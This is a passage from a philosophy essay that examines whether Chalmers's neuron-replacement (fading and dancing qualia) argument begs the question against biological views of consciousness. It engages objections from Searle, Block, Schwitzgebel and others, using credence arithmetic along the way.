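The patients are a good counterexample to behaviorism, the view that mental states are just patterns of behavior and dispositions to behave. Chalmers remarks that philosophers moved from behaviorism to functionalism partly to handle paralysis and perfect acting. Neither of Searle's versions of the example counts against organizational invariance.

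Searle makes the same slip when he speaks of "noticing behavior". A poker player who picks up an ace and keeps a straight face has noticed it in a functional sense as well as the conscious one, because the card now affects how they bet and what they remember. Chalmers himself relies on the difference between noticing and behavior when he answers an objection in his book. The objection is that his argument would also prove that anything that *behaves* like a conscious person is conscious, including a giant table that lists an output for every possible series of inputs. He answers that the argument needs systems that share a person's judgments, and that neither the table nor a perfect actor has to share them. Searle's charge is better if it contrasts conscious noticing with a functional kind that goes on inside the head, rather than with behavior.

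### If noticing is functional

Chalmers thinks many mental words have two senses. Perception in the strong sense has to be conscious, while the weak sense also covers subliminal perception. Searle had complained that on this view every conscious pain comes with a second, nonconscious state that is also called "pain". Chalmers answers that the weak sense applies to a state because of how it functions, whether or not it is conscious. In the weak sense, then, noticing a change means registering it in a way that can affect one's reasoning, memory and speech.

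Chalmers's letter is about *changes* in experience, so his dancing qualia argument is a natural test of this. Suppose that Dave sees an apple as red and his silicon isomorph sees it as blue. A surgeon could turn Dave's brain into the isomorph's in ten steps, replacing a tenth of it each time. At least one step must make a large difference to experience, because ten differences too small to notice could not add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that step, installs it as a backup beside the neurons that do the same job, and adds a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch changes the color Dave experiences but leaves his organization just as it would have been without the flip.

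In the functional sense, it is trivial that Dave notices nothing, because registering a change would be a difference in organization, and there isn't one. Triviality alone doesn't support Searle's objection, since a trivial step can still lead to an absurd result. But people who hold a biological view have no reason to find this result absurd. They think experience depends partly on material, so they should expect the switch, which changes the material, to change Dave's experience without his registering it, since functional noticing responds only to changes in organization.

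Chalmers seems to overlook this when he imagines carrying out the experiment on himself. He says that there would be no point, since everyone knows the result: he would report a constant shade of red, and would become even more convinced that organization determines experience. He grants that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". Yet if the circuit works as designed,

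Pr(report of constant red | organizational invariance) = Pr(report of constant red | biological view) = 1.

If two theories predict the same evidence with equal certainty, that evidence cannot favor either. The report would show only that the surgeon had built a good circuit. Searle's complaint is fair here, because Chalmers treats functional noticing as a check on experience, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

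Chalmers also argues that, because the molecules in a brain change all the time while its functions stay fairly steady, our own experience might be dancing from moment to moment if experience depends on more than organization. We would normally rule this out on the principle that people can notice large changes in their experience, but anyone who accepts the dancing scenario has given that principle up. A defender of a biological view can answer that swapping one sodium ion for another leaves the relevant biology alone, while swapping neurons for chips does not. That is a principled place to draw the line, although Chalmers says that only a line at the functional level would be. It is harder to say how anyone could find out *which* biological differences matter, because when organization is constant people will report the same thing whatever they experience. This is a real difficulty for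 a biological view, but it concerns what we could know and gives no direct reason to think that experience stays the same.

### If noticing is conscious

Suppose instead that "notice" has its conscious sense. Write *C* for a large change in an attentive, rational person's experience, *N* for that person's consciously noticing it, and *F* for functional noticing. Chalmers needs to show that, under the actual laws of nature, *C* never happens without *F*. He can do so in two steps:

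*C* → *N* (whoever undergoes such a change consciously notices it)

*N* → *F* (whoever consciously notices it also notices it functionally)

The switch rules out *F*. If both steps hold, it rules out *C* as well, and Dave's experience of the apple stays red.

The reply that an isomorph has no room for new beliefs supports the second step, since a person who consciously noticed the apple turning blue would believe something new. Searle is therefore wrong to say that Chalmers gives no argument that conscious and functional noticing match. Chalmers's argument relies on little that a defender of a biological view has to reject.

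But the "no room" reply does not support the first step. The apple could look different to Dave even if he has no new belief about it. He might fail to notice the change both consciously and functionally, in which case the two kinds of noticing would agree but neither would track his experience. So the reply fills only part of the gap that Searle pointed out, and the ambiguity of "notice" matters less than he thought. Even with the two senses distinguished, Chalmers still has to explain why a large change in experience could not go entirely unnoticed.

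Searle is in a weak position to make this objection, since the patient in his own silicon brain story notices everything that goes missing. If he thinks a real patient would notice too, he accepts the first step, and the "no room" reply then counts directly against him. But his review suggests a better objection. When he hits his thumb with a hammer, he says, the blow causes neurons to fire, the firing causes pain, and the pain causes him to yell "Ouch!" He says experience and functional organization match well in human beings because parts of the organization cause consciousness, and consciousness causes other parts. He concludes that consciousness explains the match and that we cannot use the match to explain consciousness.

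On this account, people notice their pains because pains cause the noticing. In Joe, a chip would send on the signals that used to depend on pain, whether or not he felt any. Someone who agrees with Searle about this should expect people with ordinary brains to notice large changes in their experience, but has no reason to expect the same of Joe. Chalmers explains the ordinary cases differently. He holds that people's judgments about their experience always have a physical explanation that need not mention the experience, and that a law of nature keeps experience in line with the organization behind those judgments. Such a law would cover Joe as well. Both accounts fit every ordinary case in which someone notices a change equally well, so Chalmers cannot use those cases to convince Searle about Joe unless he first convinces him of the law. Searle's charge survives in this form, which is the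 fault Jackson described, where the evidence supports the premise only for someone who already has the right background beliefs.

Chalmers might try to avoid this by defining his terms. In *The Conscious Mind* he treats judgments as functional states by definition, so isomorphs share them. But he also mentions the view that a belief about experience gets part of its content from the experience itself. He sets this view aside in most of the book but relies on it in later replies to critics, where he writes that a being physically like us but without experience would lack some of our beliefs. If that is right, the functional definition leaves out something that matters in conscious judgment, and Joe's beliefs about his experience might differ from Dave's even if their functional organization is the same.

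They could differ in this way without Joe noticing anything. Hawthorne, in *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, describes two men, Fred and Twin Fred, who are physical duplicates. Someone tells each of them that the right side of his visual field will change color a few times and that he won't be able to tell. Fred has been lied to and sees red throughout. The right side of Twin Fred's visual field does switch between red and blue. Each man attends to the left side and then the right, and judges, hesitantly, that *this* is the same as *this*. If such thoughts are about the color experiences the thinker is attending to, then Fred's is true, while Twin Fred's is false whenever his right side is blue. The two men have different thoughts and identical brains, but Twin Fred is no better than Fred at telling when a change has occurred.

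Hawthorne is not sure that such a case is possible, but he uses it against philosophers who, like Chalmers, are committed to its being at least logically possible. Chalmers replies that the dancing qualia scenario "involves highly unusual cognitive functioning", and compares Twin Fred to someone who sometimes thinks that 5 + 7 = 14 and cannot tell the difference. But Twin Fred's brain works exactly as Fred's does, so if his cognition is abnormal, the abnormality must lie in how his thoughts relate to his experience. Joe's thoughts would relate to his experience just as oddly, yet Chalmers maintains that Joe is unimpaired. Like "noticing", "unimpaired" seems to have both a functional sense and a more demanding one, and Chalmers needs claim (5) to be true in whichever sense makes the accuracy premise plausible.

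### A change of experience, or an experience of change

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) also accuse Chalmers of equivocating, but over a different phrase. They agree that a person could hardly experience dancing colors and report no change, but they argue that nobody in the story experiences dancing colors. When the switch flips, one experience replaces another, so there is a change of experience. They say Chalmers moves from this to an experience *of* change without arguing for that step.

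They call the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the person with the silicon one SiliBob. CarboBob sees the apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue. They think Chalmers has to say that the newly connected system experiences a change when the switch flips, and that he makes this seem obvious by writing of what "you" or "I" would see, as if a single onlooker in the rest of the brain received red pictures from one cortex and blue ones from the other. One could equally well think of the switch as changing which of two individuals we are hearing from. They decline to say which description is correct, because one can reasonably identify individuals by their material or by their organization, and either choice would beg the question.

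They then argue that the answer must be no. To experience a change, SiliBob would have to remember how the apple looked before. They say that people remember an experience by reconstructing it with some of the mechanisms that produced it, rather than by storing the experience itself. Here those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, which the switch has just replaced. SiliBob therefore sees a blue apple, remembers it as blue, and experiences no change. They add that SiliBob's physical state is the same as it would have been if his cortex had been connected all along. He would have experienced no change in that case, so he experiences none now.

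Chalmers answers that only the number of subjects matters. If there were two, he says, the argument "won't go through", so he kept the replaced part small. Replacing half a brain might create a new person, but replacing a tenth or a twentieth of it, in the visual cortex, is unlikely to. He requires one individual's experiences to change but doesn't require that individual to notice, "which obviously can't happen in this set-up". William Greenberg had raised a similar objection in 1998 and received a similar answer.

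This answers the suggestion that there are two people. Strokes often destroy part of someone's visual cortex, and nobody concludes that the patient has become a new person. But the argument about memory doesn't depend on there being two people. A single Bob whose memories changed color along with his present experience would be just as unable to notice. Someone who checks a wall against a paint sample will keep finding a match if both fade together. Chalmers accepts that Bob wouldn't notice and thinks this too strange to believe, but the argument about memory makes it less strange. It gives defenders of a biological view a reason to doubt that large changes in experience must be noticeable, without simply restating their view. Similarly, Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference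 in experience if what comes back to the front of the brain is exactly the same.

All of this explains Joe much less well. Bob's mistake is about how things looked a moment ago, and at any one time he may be right about what he is experiencing. When the surgeon turns red into blue, the apple still stands out from the leaves and dark shades still look darker than light ones. Chalmers points out that people with inverted colors would not be systematically wrong about their experience, because they do see a difference where they claim to see one. Joe claims to see many shades of red on the players' uniforms, but most of them look alike to him. He judges that two shades look different while both are in front of him, so faulty memory cannot explain his mistake.

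## Does the accuracy premise already contain the conclusion?

Two of Chalmers's principles would rule out Joe's mistake about the shades of red. One, structural coherence, is so strong that if Chalmers relied on it, he would not need the neuron replacement thought experiment. The other, the accuracy premise, is weaker, and it is the one the replacement argument needs.

### The structure of color experience

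Chalmers's principle of structural coherence says that consciousness and awareness occur together and have the same structure. He set it out briefly in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) and at length in chapter 6 of *The Conscious Mind*. He defines awareness in purely functional terms. A system is aware of some information if it can use that information directly to control a wide range of behavior. Someone who sees a red book is aware of it because they can reach for it, point to its corners or mention it in conversation.

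Chalmers's main example is color. The colors people experience vary along three dimensions, such as hue, saturation and intensity. The visual system also analyzes light along three axes, and later processes in the brain use the resulting information. Every difference between two experienced colors therefore corresponds to a difference in the information available for controlling behavior. Chalmers says we should expect this even before doing any neuroscience, because if people can report that two colors look different, something in their heads must represent the difference.

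He applies the same reasoning to the layout of the visual field, which people can trace with a finger, and to its resolution, which is high in the center and low at the edges. It also applies to intensity, since an intense pain takes up more of a person's later processing than a faint one.

The principle of structural coherence covers only the structure of experience. If someone's experiences of red and green were swapped, all the similarities and differences among their colors could stay the same, so the swap would not violate the principle. Chalmers also grants that the principle is not logically necessary, because one can imagine all the processing happening without any experience. He proposes it as a law of nature that holds "for any system, anywhere in space-time" (*The Conscious Mind*).

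### Why coherence cannot be the premise

Suppose Chalmers used that law as a premise against a biological view. Robot's circuits register the colors of the uniforms, and Robot can use this information in every way Dave can. Robot is therefore aware of the colors in Chalmers's sense, and by the law it also has experiences with the same structure as Dave's. This two-step argument would not need the replacement surgery or Joe. Chalmers acknowledges something like this at the start of his next chapter, where he says that he has already argued, "in effect", for a version of organizational invariance. It is only a version because Robot's color experiences might still be inverted relative to Dave's.

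Someone who holds a biological view has no reason to accept this law. Under this law, a functional property is enough for consciousness whatever the system is made of, which is almost exactly what they deny. If the replacement argument depended on it, Searle's charge would be correct.

Chalmers sometimes writes as if the accuracy premise did contain the conclusion. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* describes his thought experiment about the switch as drawing on "familiar facts about the coherence between consciousness and cognitive processing". In the paper on fading qualia, Chalmers objects that Joe's condition would imply "a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition". But a biological view implies an even stronger dissociation in Robot, which has all of Dave's information processing and no experience. If dissociation were absurd in itself, Robot would be enough to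 show that the biological view is absurd, and the argument would not need Joe. Joe is supposed to be harder to believe in than Robot because Joe is conscious and is mistaken about his own experience.

### A narrower principle

Chalmers calls "that object is red" a first-order judgment, and a judgment about one's own experience, such as "I am having a red experience", a second-order judgment. Structural coherence connects experience with first-order states. Chalmers considers even "judgment" slightly too strong a word for these states. In an example he takes from Fred Dretske, a person sees all seven fingers that someone holds up but, without time to count them, judges that there are eight. The accuracy premise instead connects experience with second-order judgments, which people make much less often because they usually think about the objects they perceive and not about their experience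 of them. The premise applies only to subjects who are conscious, rational and unimpaired, and it rules out only systematic error.

The difference matters if the surgeon operates on a dog. Chalmers thinks it likely that a dog has a visual experience of a fire hydrant. Suppose the surgeon replaces the dog's neurons one by one, and the experience fades while the dog keeps trotting up to the hydrant. This would violate structural coherence but probably not the accuracy premise, because the dog probably makes no judgments about its own experience that could be wrong. Organizational invariance covers dogs too, so Chalmers would have to extend his conclusion from humans to dogs.

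In chapter 6, the claim closest to the accuracy premise is Chalmers's reliability principle, which says that our second-order judgments are "by and large correct". Besides blindness denial, he lists some milder exceptions, such as a distracted person taking a loud noise for a pain, or someone calling a crimson experience maroon. He says he won't justify the principle in detail because it is not one of the principles he mainly cares about. This is a little awkward, since the fading qualia argument in the next chapter relies on something very close to it.

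He does give three brief reasons for the principle. The first is that if second-order judgments were all wrong, nobody could begin a theory of consciousness, because those judgments are much of the data. That is true, but theorists only need the judgments of the people they have studied to be roughly right, and all of those people have ordinary brains. The second is that the principle is common sense. But common sense also comes from dealing with ordinary people, and it includes no settled view about anyone who is half silicon. The third, the only one that might extend the principle to Joe, is that each of us finds it plausible in our own case and can apply it to others on grounds of "homogeneity and simplicity".

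### What the premise implies by itself

The accuracy premise does not imply that Robot is conscious. It applies only to conscious subjects, so an unconscious Robot is no exception to it, however often Robot announces that the uniforms look bright. Nor does it imply that a biological view is false. There are several ways the laws of nature could be on which such a view is true and the premise has no exceptions at all:

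- Nothing artificial can take over a neuron's work inside a living brain, though someone could build Robot from scratch. Claim (2) is then false, and there are no half-replaced people to be mistaken.
- Experience stays vivid until one particular replacement and then vanishes. Claim (3) is false. Everyone before that point is right about their experience, and nobody after it has any.
- Judgments change along with experience, so that Joe judges his experience to be pale when it is pale, whatever his mouth says. Claim (4) is false.
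- Silicon impairs a person's reason without changing their functional organization. Claim (5) is false, and the premise does not apply to Joe.

Mogensen adds a variation on the second, in which there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe is conscious.

These possibilities may be far-fetched, but none involves a contradiction. Chalmers therefore needs all of claims (2) to (5) to get from the accuracy premise to the conclusion that Robot is conscious. The argument is not circular in the way that the inference from Sam Clemens to Mark Twain is.

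Organizational invariance does not imply the accuracy premise either. If Dave were wrong about his own experience, invariance would only imply that Joe and Robot were wrong in the same way. But if Dave is right, as everyone assumes, then invariance implies that Joe is right too, because Joe has the same experience as Dave and, by claim (4), makes the same judgments about it. So given that Dave is right, anyone who already believes in invariance has a strong reason to accept the premise. It is harder to say whether anyone else does.

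### Evidence from people with neurons

On a restricted version of the accuracy premise, a conscious, rational, unimpaired subject *with a wholly biological brain* is not systematically wrong about its own experience. The full premise implies this and extends it to all other conscious, rational, unimpaired subjects, including Joe. A defender of a biological view can readily accept the restricted version, but needs a reason to accept the extension.

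The ordinary cases that Chalmers cites fit the restricted premise equally well, since they all involve people with neurons.

The direct evidence is narrower still, since Chalmers says that his evidence for linking consciousness with awareness comes "ultimately, for me, from my own case". Nobody has an "experience meter" to point at other people, so researchers have to assume some link between what people report and what they experience before they can use the reports. Chalmers discusses blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess far better than chance whether a light there is red or green. He denies that this shows awareness without experience, because we think these patients lack the experience on the grounds that they lack the usual access to the information. We drew that conclusion from how the patients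 function, so it cannot count against a link between function and experience. He adds that such cases can only "bolster and refine" his principle. But if no result could have counted against the principle, a favorable result does little to support it.

It would be an exaggeration to say that ordinary cases provide no evidence at all for the full premise. Suppose someone begins by giving a probability of 0.3 to the full premise, 0.3 to the view that only the restricted one is true, and 0.4 to the view that even ordinary people are often badly wrong about their experience. They then find that the people they know, themselves included, seem to be roughly right. Say that this finding, *E*, is certain on either of the first two views and has a probability of 0.1 on the third. By Bayes's rule,

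Pr(full premise | *E*) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

The finding raises the probability of the full premise from 0.3 to 0.47, so it does support that premise. But the probability that only the restricted premise is true also rises to 0.47. Both rise because the finding makes it unlikely that people are generally unreliable. More findings of this kind could bring both probabilities closer to 0.5, but could never put one ahead of the other. Nearly everyone in the dispute about Joe already thinks that ordinary people are roughly right. For them, further ordinary cases do not change the chance that Joe is right as well, so the argument fits Jackson's description of evidence that is no use to the hearer.

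Sebastián, in *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, makes a parallel argument about a different view, on which consciousness depends on the inner nature of the fundamental particles. Physics describes only what particles do, which leaves open the possibility of two kinds that behave identically, only one of which can support experience. In the example, Marta's brain consists entirely of the right kind, and she has a terrible headache. A surgeon switches her from the relevant circuit to a duplicate made of the wrong kind. Her headache stops, but she still believes she has it.

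Before the operation, Marta has the same evidence about experience as a counterpart whose world contains only the right kind of particle. Any reason the counterpart has to think that experience never fades unnoticed is therefore one Marta has too, even though experience can fade unnoticed in her world. Sebastián concludes that someone who accepts this view of particles has "no non-question-begging reason" to assume that they do not live in Marta's world, and so can no longer use the fading qualia argument to support organizational invariance. The target is Chalmers, who has been sympathetic to both this view of particles and organizational invariance.

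The argument extends easily to biology. Organization might be enough for experience in one possible world, while neurons are needed in another. Until somebody builds a silicon neuron, people in the two worlds could have exactly the same experiences and judgments about them. They couldn't tell by introspection which world they were in.

But this does not quite show that they have no reason to prefer one answer. There is also a possible world where the sun has always risen but will not rise tomorrow, and people there have the same evidence as we do. Sebastián replies that which possibilities matter depends on the discussion. A clear night sky is good evidence that tomorrow will be sunny for someone deciding whether to look for an umbrella, but not in a debate about whether the laws of nature will continue to hold. Chalmers could answer that a possibility may deserve discussion and still be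 improbable. When the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, people often prefer the simpler one, and he thinks the full premise is simpler.

### Newton's laws and gold

Chalmers argues for simplicity by asking what consciousness might require besides awareness, an extra ingredient he calls the X-factor. All the evidence from his own life is compatible with a law on which awareness produces consciousness only in Australians, only within a hundred million miles of a star, or only in David Chalmers. Nobody takes these laws seriously, because the added conditions explain nothing. He thinks a requirement of cell-based biology is just as arbitrary, and compares it to a clause exempting anything made of gold from Newton's third law.

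He uses the comparison to defend structural coherence, but it supports the accuracy premise at least as well. Nobody needs an experiment to find out whether a new plastic has weight. Someone who says that clear-headed people are roughly right about their experience, except when chips have replaced half of their neurons, seems to need a reason for the exception.

This is the best reply to the charge of begging the question. It gives a reason for the premise that does not depend on the conclusion, since a person can object to unexplained exceptions without having considered silicon brains. By Fischer and Pendergraft's standard, the premise then has independent support. Whether that support is sufficient depends on how strong a reason simplicity provides.

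The example of gold makes the reply look stronger than it is. Newton's laws were meant to be fundamental, whereas Chalmers says that his coherence principles are probably not fundamental and may have exceptions "around the edges". Regularities that aren't fundamental often depend on the material. Most liquids expand when warmed, but water just above its freezing point contracts. Searle thinks that consciousness is "as restricted in its biology" as the secretion of bile, and no one thinks the laws of nature are strangely complicated because bile comes from livers. Still, someone who had watched a dozen liquids expand would have been right to expect the same of water until they learned something about its molecules. It is reasonable to extend a regularity to new cases until there is a specific reason to expect an exception.

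Some biological views offer such a reason. If pains cause people's judgments about them, as Searle holds, there is little reason to expect accurate judgments from someone whose chips cannot produce the pain. Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If that is right, being alive matters to the accuracy premise in a way that being Australian does not, because the restriction would follow from a theory of what experience is. The comparison with gold is a much stronger objection to someone who says only that neurons must matter somehow and has no idea why.

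The two sides also have different reasons to expect simplicity. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* treats experience as fundamental, and infers that a theory of it should look more like physics than like biology, where theories have "a certain complexity and messiness". In the book, Chalmers explains belief in an X-factor as a by-product of materialism. He thinks people sense that consciousness is something more than organization but also assume that everything is physical, so they look for a physical ingredient to explain the rest. He argues that biology cannot explain it, because consciousness seems to be something more than biology too, and that anyone who gives up materialism no longer needs the ingredient.

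Searle rejects this dualism. As a biological naturalist, he should expect the laws of consciousness to be as untidy, and as dependent on particular materials, as the rest of biology. The preference for simple laws does not assume that Robot is conscious. But a reader who gives it as much weight as Chalmers does has probably already accepted much of his metaphysics, and a defender of a biological view usually hasn't.

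If simplicity is a good enough reason to extend the accuracy premise from ordinary people to Joe, it may also be a good enough reason to extend structural coherence from ordinary people to Robot, which would make the replacement argument unnecessary. I think the argument still has the advantage of a shorter extrapolation. Joe is conscious, half of his brain is still neurons, and the premise requires only that he not be wrong about nearly everything he experiences. A person might doubt that simplicity can support a law about every possible system and yet think it can support this narrower premise. But to use the argument, they also have to accept claims (2) to (5).

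Chalmers might say instead that Joe is simply not credible, and that we can see this without extrapolating from anything. He would then be relying on intuition about an unfamiliar case, as his opponents do about the population of China. Chalmers answers them that intuition is "unreliable as a guide to empirical possibility", especially where consciousness is concerned, and if he is right, his intuition about Joe is unreliable too.

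### Whom the argument can move

Because a person's doubts about the six claims must add up to at least 1, the argument moves different readers by different amounts. It is convenient to treat claims (2) to (5) as a package and write *q* for the person's confidence that all four hold. Then

[1 − Pr(1)] + [1 − *q*] + [1 − Pr(6)] ≥ 1, so Pr(1) ≤ 2 − *q* − Pr(6).

If a reader is 90 percent confident in the package and 95 percent confident in the accuracy premise, their credence in (1), that Dave is conscious and Robot is not, can be at most 2 − 0.9 − 0.95 = 0.15. The replacement argument is very strong for this reader.

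A second reader is also 90 percent confident in the package, but has a credence of 0.6 in (1), perhaps because they find Searle's account of pain convincing. By the same rule, their credence in the accuracy premise can be at most 0.5. They can still be 95 percent sure of the restricted premise, and so trust their own introspection and that of everyone they have met, because all the additional doubt is about people with silicon in their heads.

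Neither reader has made an arithmetic mistake or has to change their mind. The argument is most useful to someone who has never considered the claims together. Suppose a third reader starts with 0.6 in (1), 0.9 in the package and 0.95 in the accuracy premise. Their doubts add up to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55, but they need to total at least 1, so the reader must add another 0.45. If they divide it equally among the three, they end up with 0.45 in (1), 0.75 in the package and 0.8 in the accuracy premise. They no longer think it more likely than not that Robot would be unconscious. Chalmers has not begged the question against them, because he used only what they already believed.

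The second reader differs from the first mainly in how likely they think it is that the restricted premise, if true, extends to people like Joe. Call this probability *s*. A reader who is 95 percent sure of the restricted premise has a credence of 0.95 × *s* in the full one. With 90 percent confidence in the package, the argument forces their credence in (1) below one half only if the full premise gets more than 0.6, which means that *s* must be above about 0.63. (Block's doubt that Joe is unimpaired would lower *q* and raise this threshold, and so would a lower opinion of introspection in general, such as Schwitzgebel's.)

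Ordinary cases of accurate introspection do not change *s*. A preference for laws without exceptions raises it, and a plausible account of why experience needs living tissue lowers it. A person whose only objection to a conscious Robot is that it sounds absurd has no such account, and for them the comparison with gold could raise *s* above the threshold. Someone who thinks there is good evidence that experience depends on, say, metabolism can reasonably keep *s* low, and the replacement argument can't persuade them until they are shown what is wrong with that evidence.

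## Is the half-replaced person a reliable judge of their own experience?

Joe insists that the players' uniforms look bright red to him, and on a biological view he is wrong. Chalmers finds it incredible that someone conscious, rational and unimpaired could be wrong about this. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, replies that Joe is badly impaired, because his introspection (his way of telling what he is experiencing) does not work. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that the readers Chalmers hopes to persuade have no more reason to trust Joe than to trust Robot. Both critics grant, for the sake of argument, that chips could do the work of neurons, and think it very unlikely that experience would vanish when a single neuron is replaced. Block knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which destroying a single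 neuron has massive effects.

### Is anything wrong with Joe?

Chalmers attributes blind patients' insistence that they can see to damaged cognition, so he has to show that Joe's cognition isn't similarly damaged. He argues that Joe's mind works as well as Dave's because the two are functional isomorphs.

Block finds two meanings in "functional pathology", which Chalmers says Joe does not have. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that they are seeing pink, but Joe's doesn't. He judges that he is seeing bright red and would deny seeing pink if asked. So in a legitimate sense, something in him has stopped functioning. He counts as healthy only if we look at what his states cause and ignore what they are like to have, which Block sees no neutral reason to do. One could justify it by assuming that what a state is like depends only on its function, but Chalmers has to show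 that this is true.

Chalmers may define "unimpaired" however he likes, but his choice determines what the accuracy premise means. If anyone organized like a healthy person counts as unimpaired (the functional standard), claim (5) is true by stipulation. The accuracy premise then means that no conscious being organized like a healthy, rational person is systematically wrong about their experience, and a defender of a biological view will regard Joe as an exception. If introspection is instead unimpaired only when it gets experience right, the accuracy premise is close to a tautology, but claim (5) now implies that Joe is right about his experience. Block is entitled to call that false, since Chalmers is supposing, for the *reductio*, that Joe's experience has faded and his judgments haven't. Chalmers would beg the question if he used the functional standard to show that Joe is unimpaired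 and then relied on how obvious the accuracy premise seems under the other standard.

Evolutionary history does not settle which standard is right, because it fits either account of what introspection is for. A heart that fails to pump is defective because hearts kept our ancestors alive by pumping, but it is hard to say what introspection did for them. A blog post, Vacchablogga's *fading qualia*, points out that an accurate judge of experience has no greater reproductive fitness than a functionally identical judge who is always mistaken. Joe's introspection works perfectly if its function is to produce useful behavior, but it is failing if its function is to register pains and colors and it helped our ancestors by doing so.

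Even a favorable answer would not help Chalmers much, because a system can do what it evolved to do and still be inaccurate. Block borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The error makes the animal flee sooner, which may help it more than an accurate estimate would.

Chalmers would do better to name the faults he has in mind. Joe is not distracted or deceiving himself, his beliefs are coherent, and he does not make up stories to fill gaps in his knowledge. Both sides can check for these faults without first agreeing about Joe's experience. Block considers a version of the list that ends with "other conditions that make introspection unreliable", and says that leaving Joe's condition off it would beg the question. If Chalmers drops that last item, claim (5) is plainly true. But the accuracy premise then becomes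 the claim that only the listed faults could make a conscious person systematically wrong, and the list includes only faults people have already come across. Similarly, a navigator who had sailed only in wooden ships might list bent needles and worn pivots as the causes of compass error, but omit iron hulls, which deflect even a sound needle.

As evidence that such lists are incomplete, Block describes patients who are paralyzed on one side and deny it. When a doctor tells them to raise the paralyzed arm, they say that they have, though they can see it lying still. The example is weaker than he needs. He grants that these patients are not fully rational, since they fall over when they try to walk, and Chalmers has already excluded people like that. He also notes that the doctors ask about the arm, not the patient's experience of it. He infers from the case that reasoning and deciding are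 one set of mechanisms and the link from experience to judgment is another, so the link could fail while the reasoning stayed sound.

Evidence from healthy people would be more telling. Mogensen thinks some theories of consciousness predict that healthy people can have experiences that escape introspection. On Victor Lamme's theory, for example, activity confined to the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, even when it is not available for report. If Lamme is right, experience and judgment are less tightly connected in ordinary brains than Chalmers supposes. Still, overlooking an experience is less strange than what Joe does, which is to confidently report differences he does not experience between shades of red.

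Block also runs the replacement argument against a theory he doesn't believe. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose hold that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. Joe has fewer microtubules than Dave, so on their theory we would expect his experience to be diminished and his reports of it to be wrong. Block thinks Hameroff and Penrose could accept this without worry, because in every familiar case people had working microtubules when they described their experience, and those cases give no reason to expect accurate reports from someone whose microtubules are gone.

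Block compares Joe's reports to a text message he might send himself, "Just ran out of milk". The message is normally good evidence that he used to have milk, but if the world had come into existence a moment ago, it would be misleading, as would all other evidence of the past. Block says that such massive unreliability is not impossible just because it is unprecedented. Chalmers could agree, because he claims only that Joe's error is very unlikely, and he mentions a world created five minutes ago as something nobody should take seriously. The comparison is stronger as a point about explanation. Someone with good reason to think that the world had just begun would not be further puzzled by the misleading message. Likewise, someone with good reason to think that experience needs neurons already expects Joe to be wrong, and needs a separate reason to find the error incredible.

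### Trusting Joe while doubting Robot

Schwitzgebel adapts his objection to Chalmers's argument from a critique, written with David Udell, of Susan Schneider's "chip test" for machine consciousness. Here *r*₀ is the person before surgery, *r*ₙ is the system with all *n* neurons replaced, and *r*ᵢ is any stage in between. When asked whether it is conscious, *r*ₙ says yes. People who believe it do not need Chalmers's argument. The argument is for people who don't, and it requires them to accept that *r*ᵢ could not be badly wrong about its experience. They are entitled to ask why they should trust *r*ᵢ about this when they don't trust *r*ₙ.

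On some views, introspection cannot go wrong. A judgment such as "I'm experiencing *this*" contains the experience it is about, so a process that misrepresents experience isn't introspection. Doubters who hold such a view will say that *r*ₙ only seems to introspect. They must then wonder whether *r*ᵢ introspects or also only seems to, and the infallibility of real introspection doesn't settle that question. On other views, introspection is a fallible way of gathering information about a separate mental state. Doubters who accept this can say that *r*ₙ introspects and gets the wrong answer, in which case *r*ᵢ might do so too. Of the six claims, these fallibilists reject the accuracy premise, whereas the infallibilists can keep it and doubt that Joe is equipped to introspect, which is close to Block's doubt about claim (5).

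In a second post with the same title (2024), Schwitzgebel considers two stages fairly close together, stage I and stage J. Stage J is so close to Robot that if Robot isn't conscious, neither is stage J, but this doesn't follow for stage I. The doubters distrust stage J's reports for the same reasons they distrust Robot's, and stage I's brain is nearly the same as stage J's. We could start with Dave, whom everyone trusts, and extend that trust along the series, or start with Robot and extend the distrust back. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either direction. He accepts a conclusion similar to Chalmers's on other grounds, so he isn't arguing that consciousness requires neurons.

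The 2024 post supposes that the reader is neutral about Robot, which makes the symmetry less obvious. A neutral reader doesn't count Robot's reports as evidence but doesn't think they are false either, and so has no distrust to extend to Joe. But Chalmers argues by supposing that Robot is unconscious and looking for an absurdity. Under that supposition, even a neutral reader must accept that Robot's fluent reports describe no experience. The reader's trust in Joe helps Chalmers only if it survives that supposition.

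Schwitzgebel gives a reason to think it wouldn't. He imagines a brain module that introspects by querying other regions and forming judgments from their replies. One region normally hosts the experience of thirst, and chips have replaced its neurons. When the module queries that region, the chips send back exactly the signal that the neurons would have sent during thirst, because the surgeon designed them to. Joe concludes that he still feels thirsty, as vividly as ever. If silicon cannot support experience, he is wrong, and the design of the chips fully explains why. Schwitzgebel calls the module a cartoon, but the explanation does not depend on its details, because whatever processes produce Joe's judgments receive the same signals they would have received from neurons.

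### Somebody in there to be wrong

Chalmers can distinguish Joe from Robot on the obvious ground that Joe is conscious and Robot is not. He draws this distinction himself when he says that in Robot there is, in a sense, nobody to be wrong. Nobody finds it awkward to believe a person who says "I'm in pain" while ignoring a recording of the same words. Schwitzgebel therefore goes too far in saying that no view of introspection lets us stably trust Joe while distrusting Robot.

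Michael Tye, who defends a version of the replacement argument, gives up this advantage by focusing on the being at the end of the process rather than the half-replaced person. Block quotes him as finding it "difficult to swallow" that this being could be fully rational and radically mistaken about its experience. People who doubt that the being is conscious already accept that, if they grant that it has beliefs at all.

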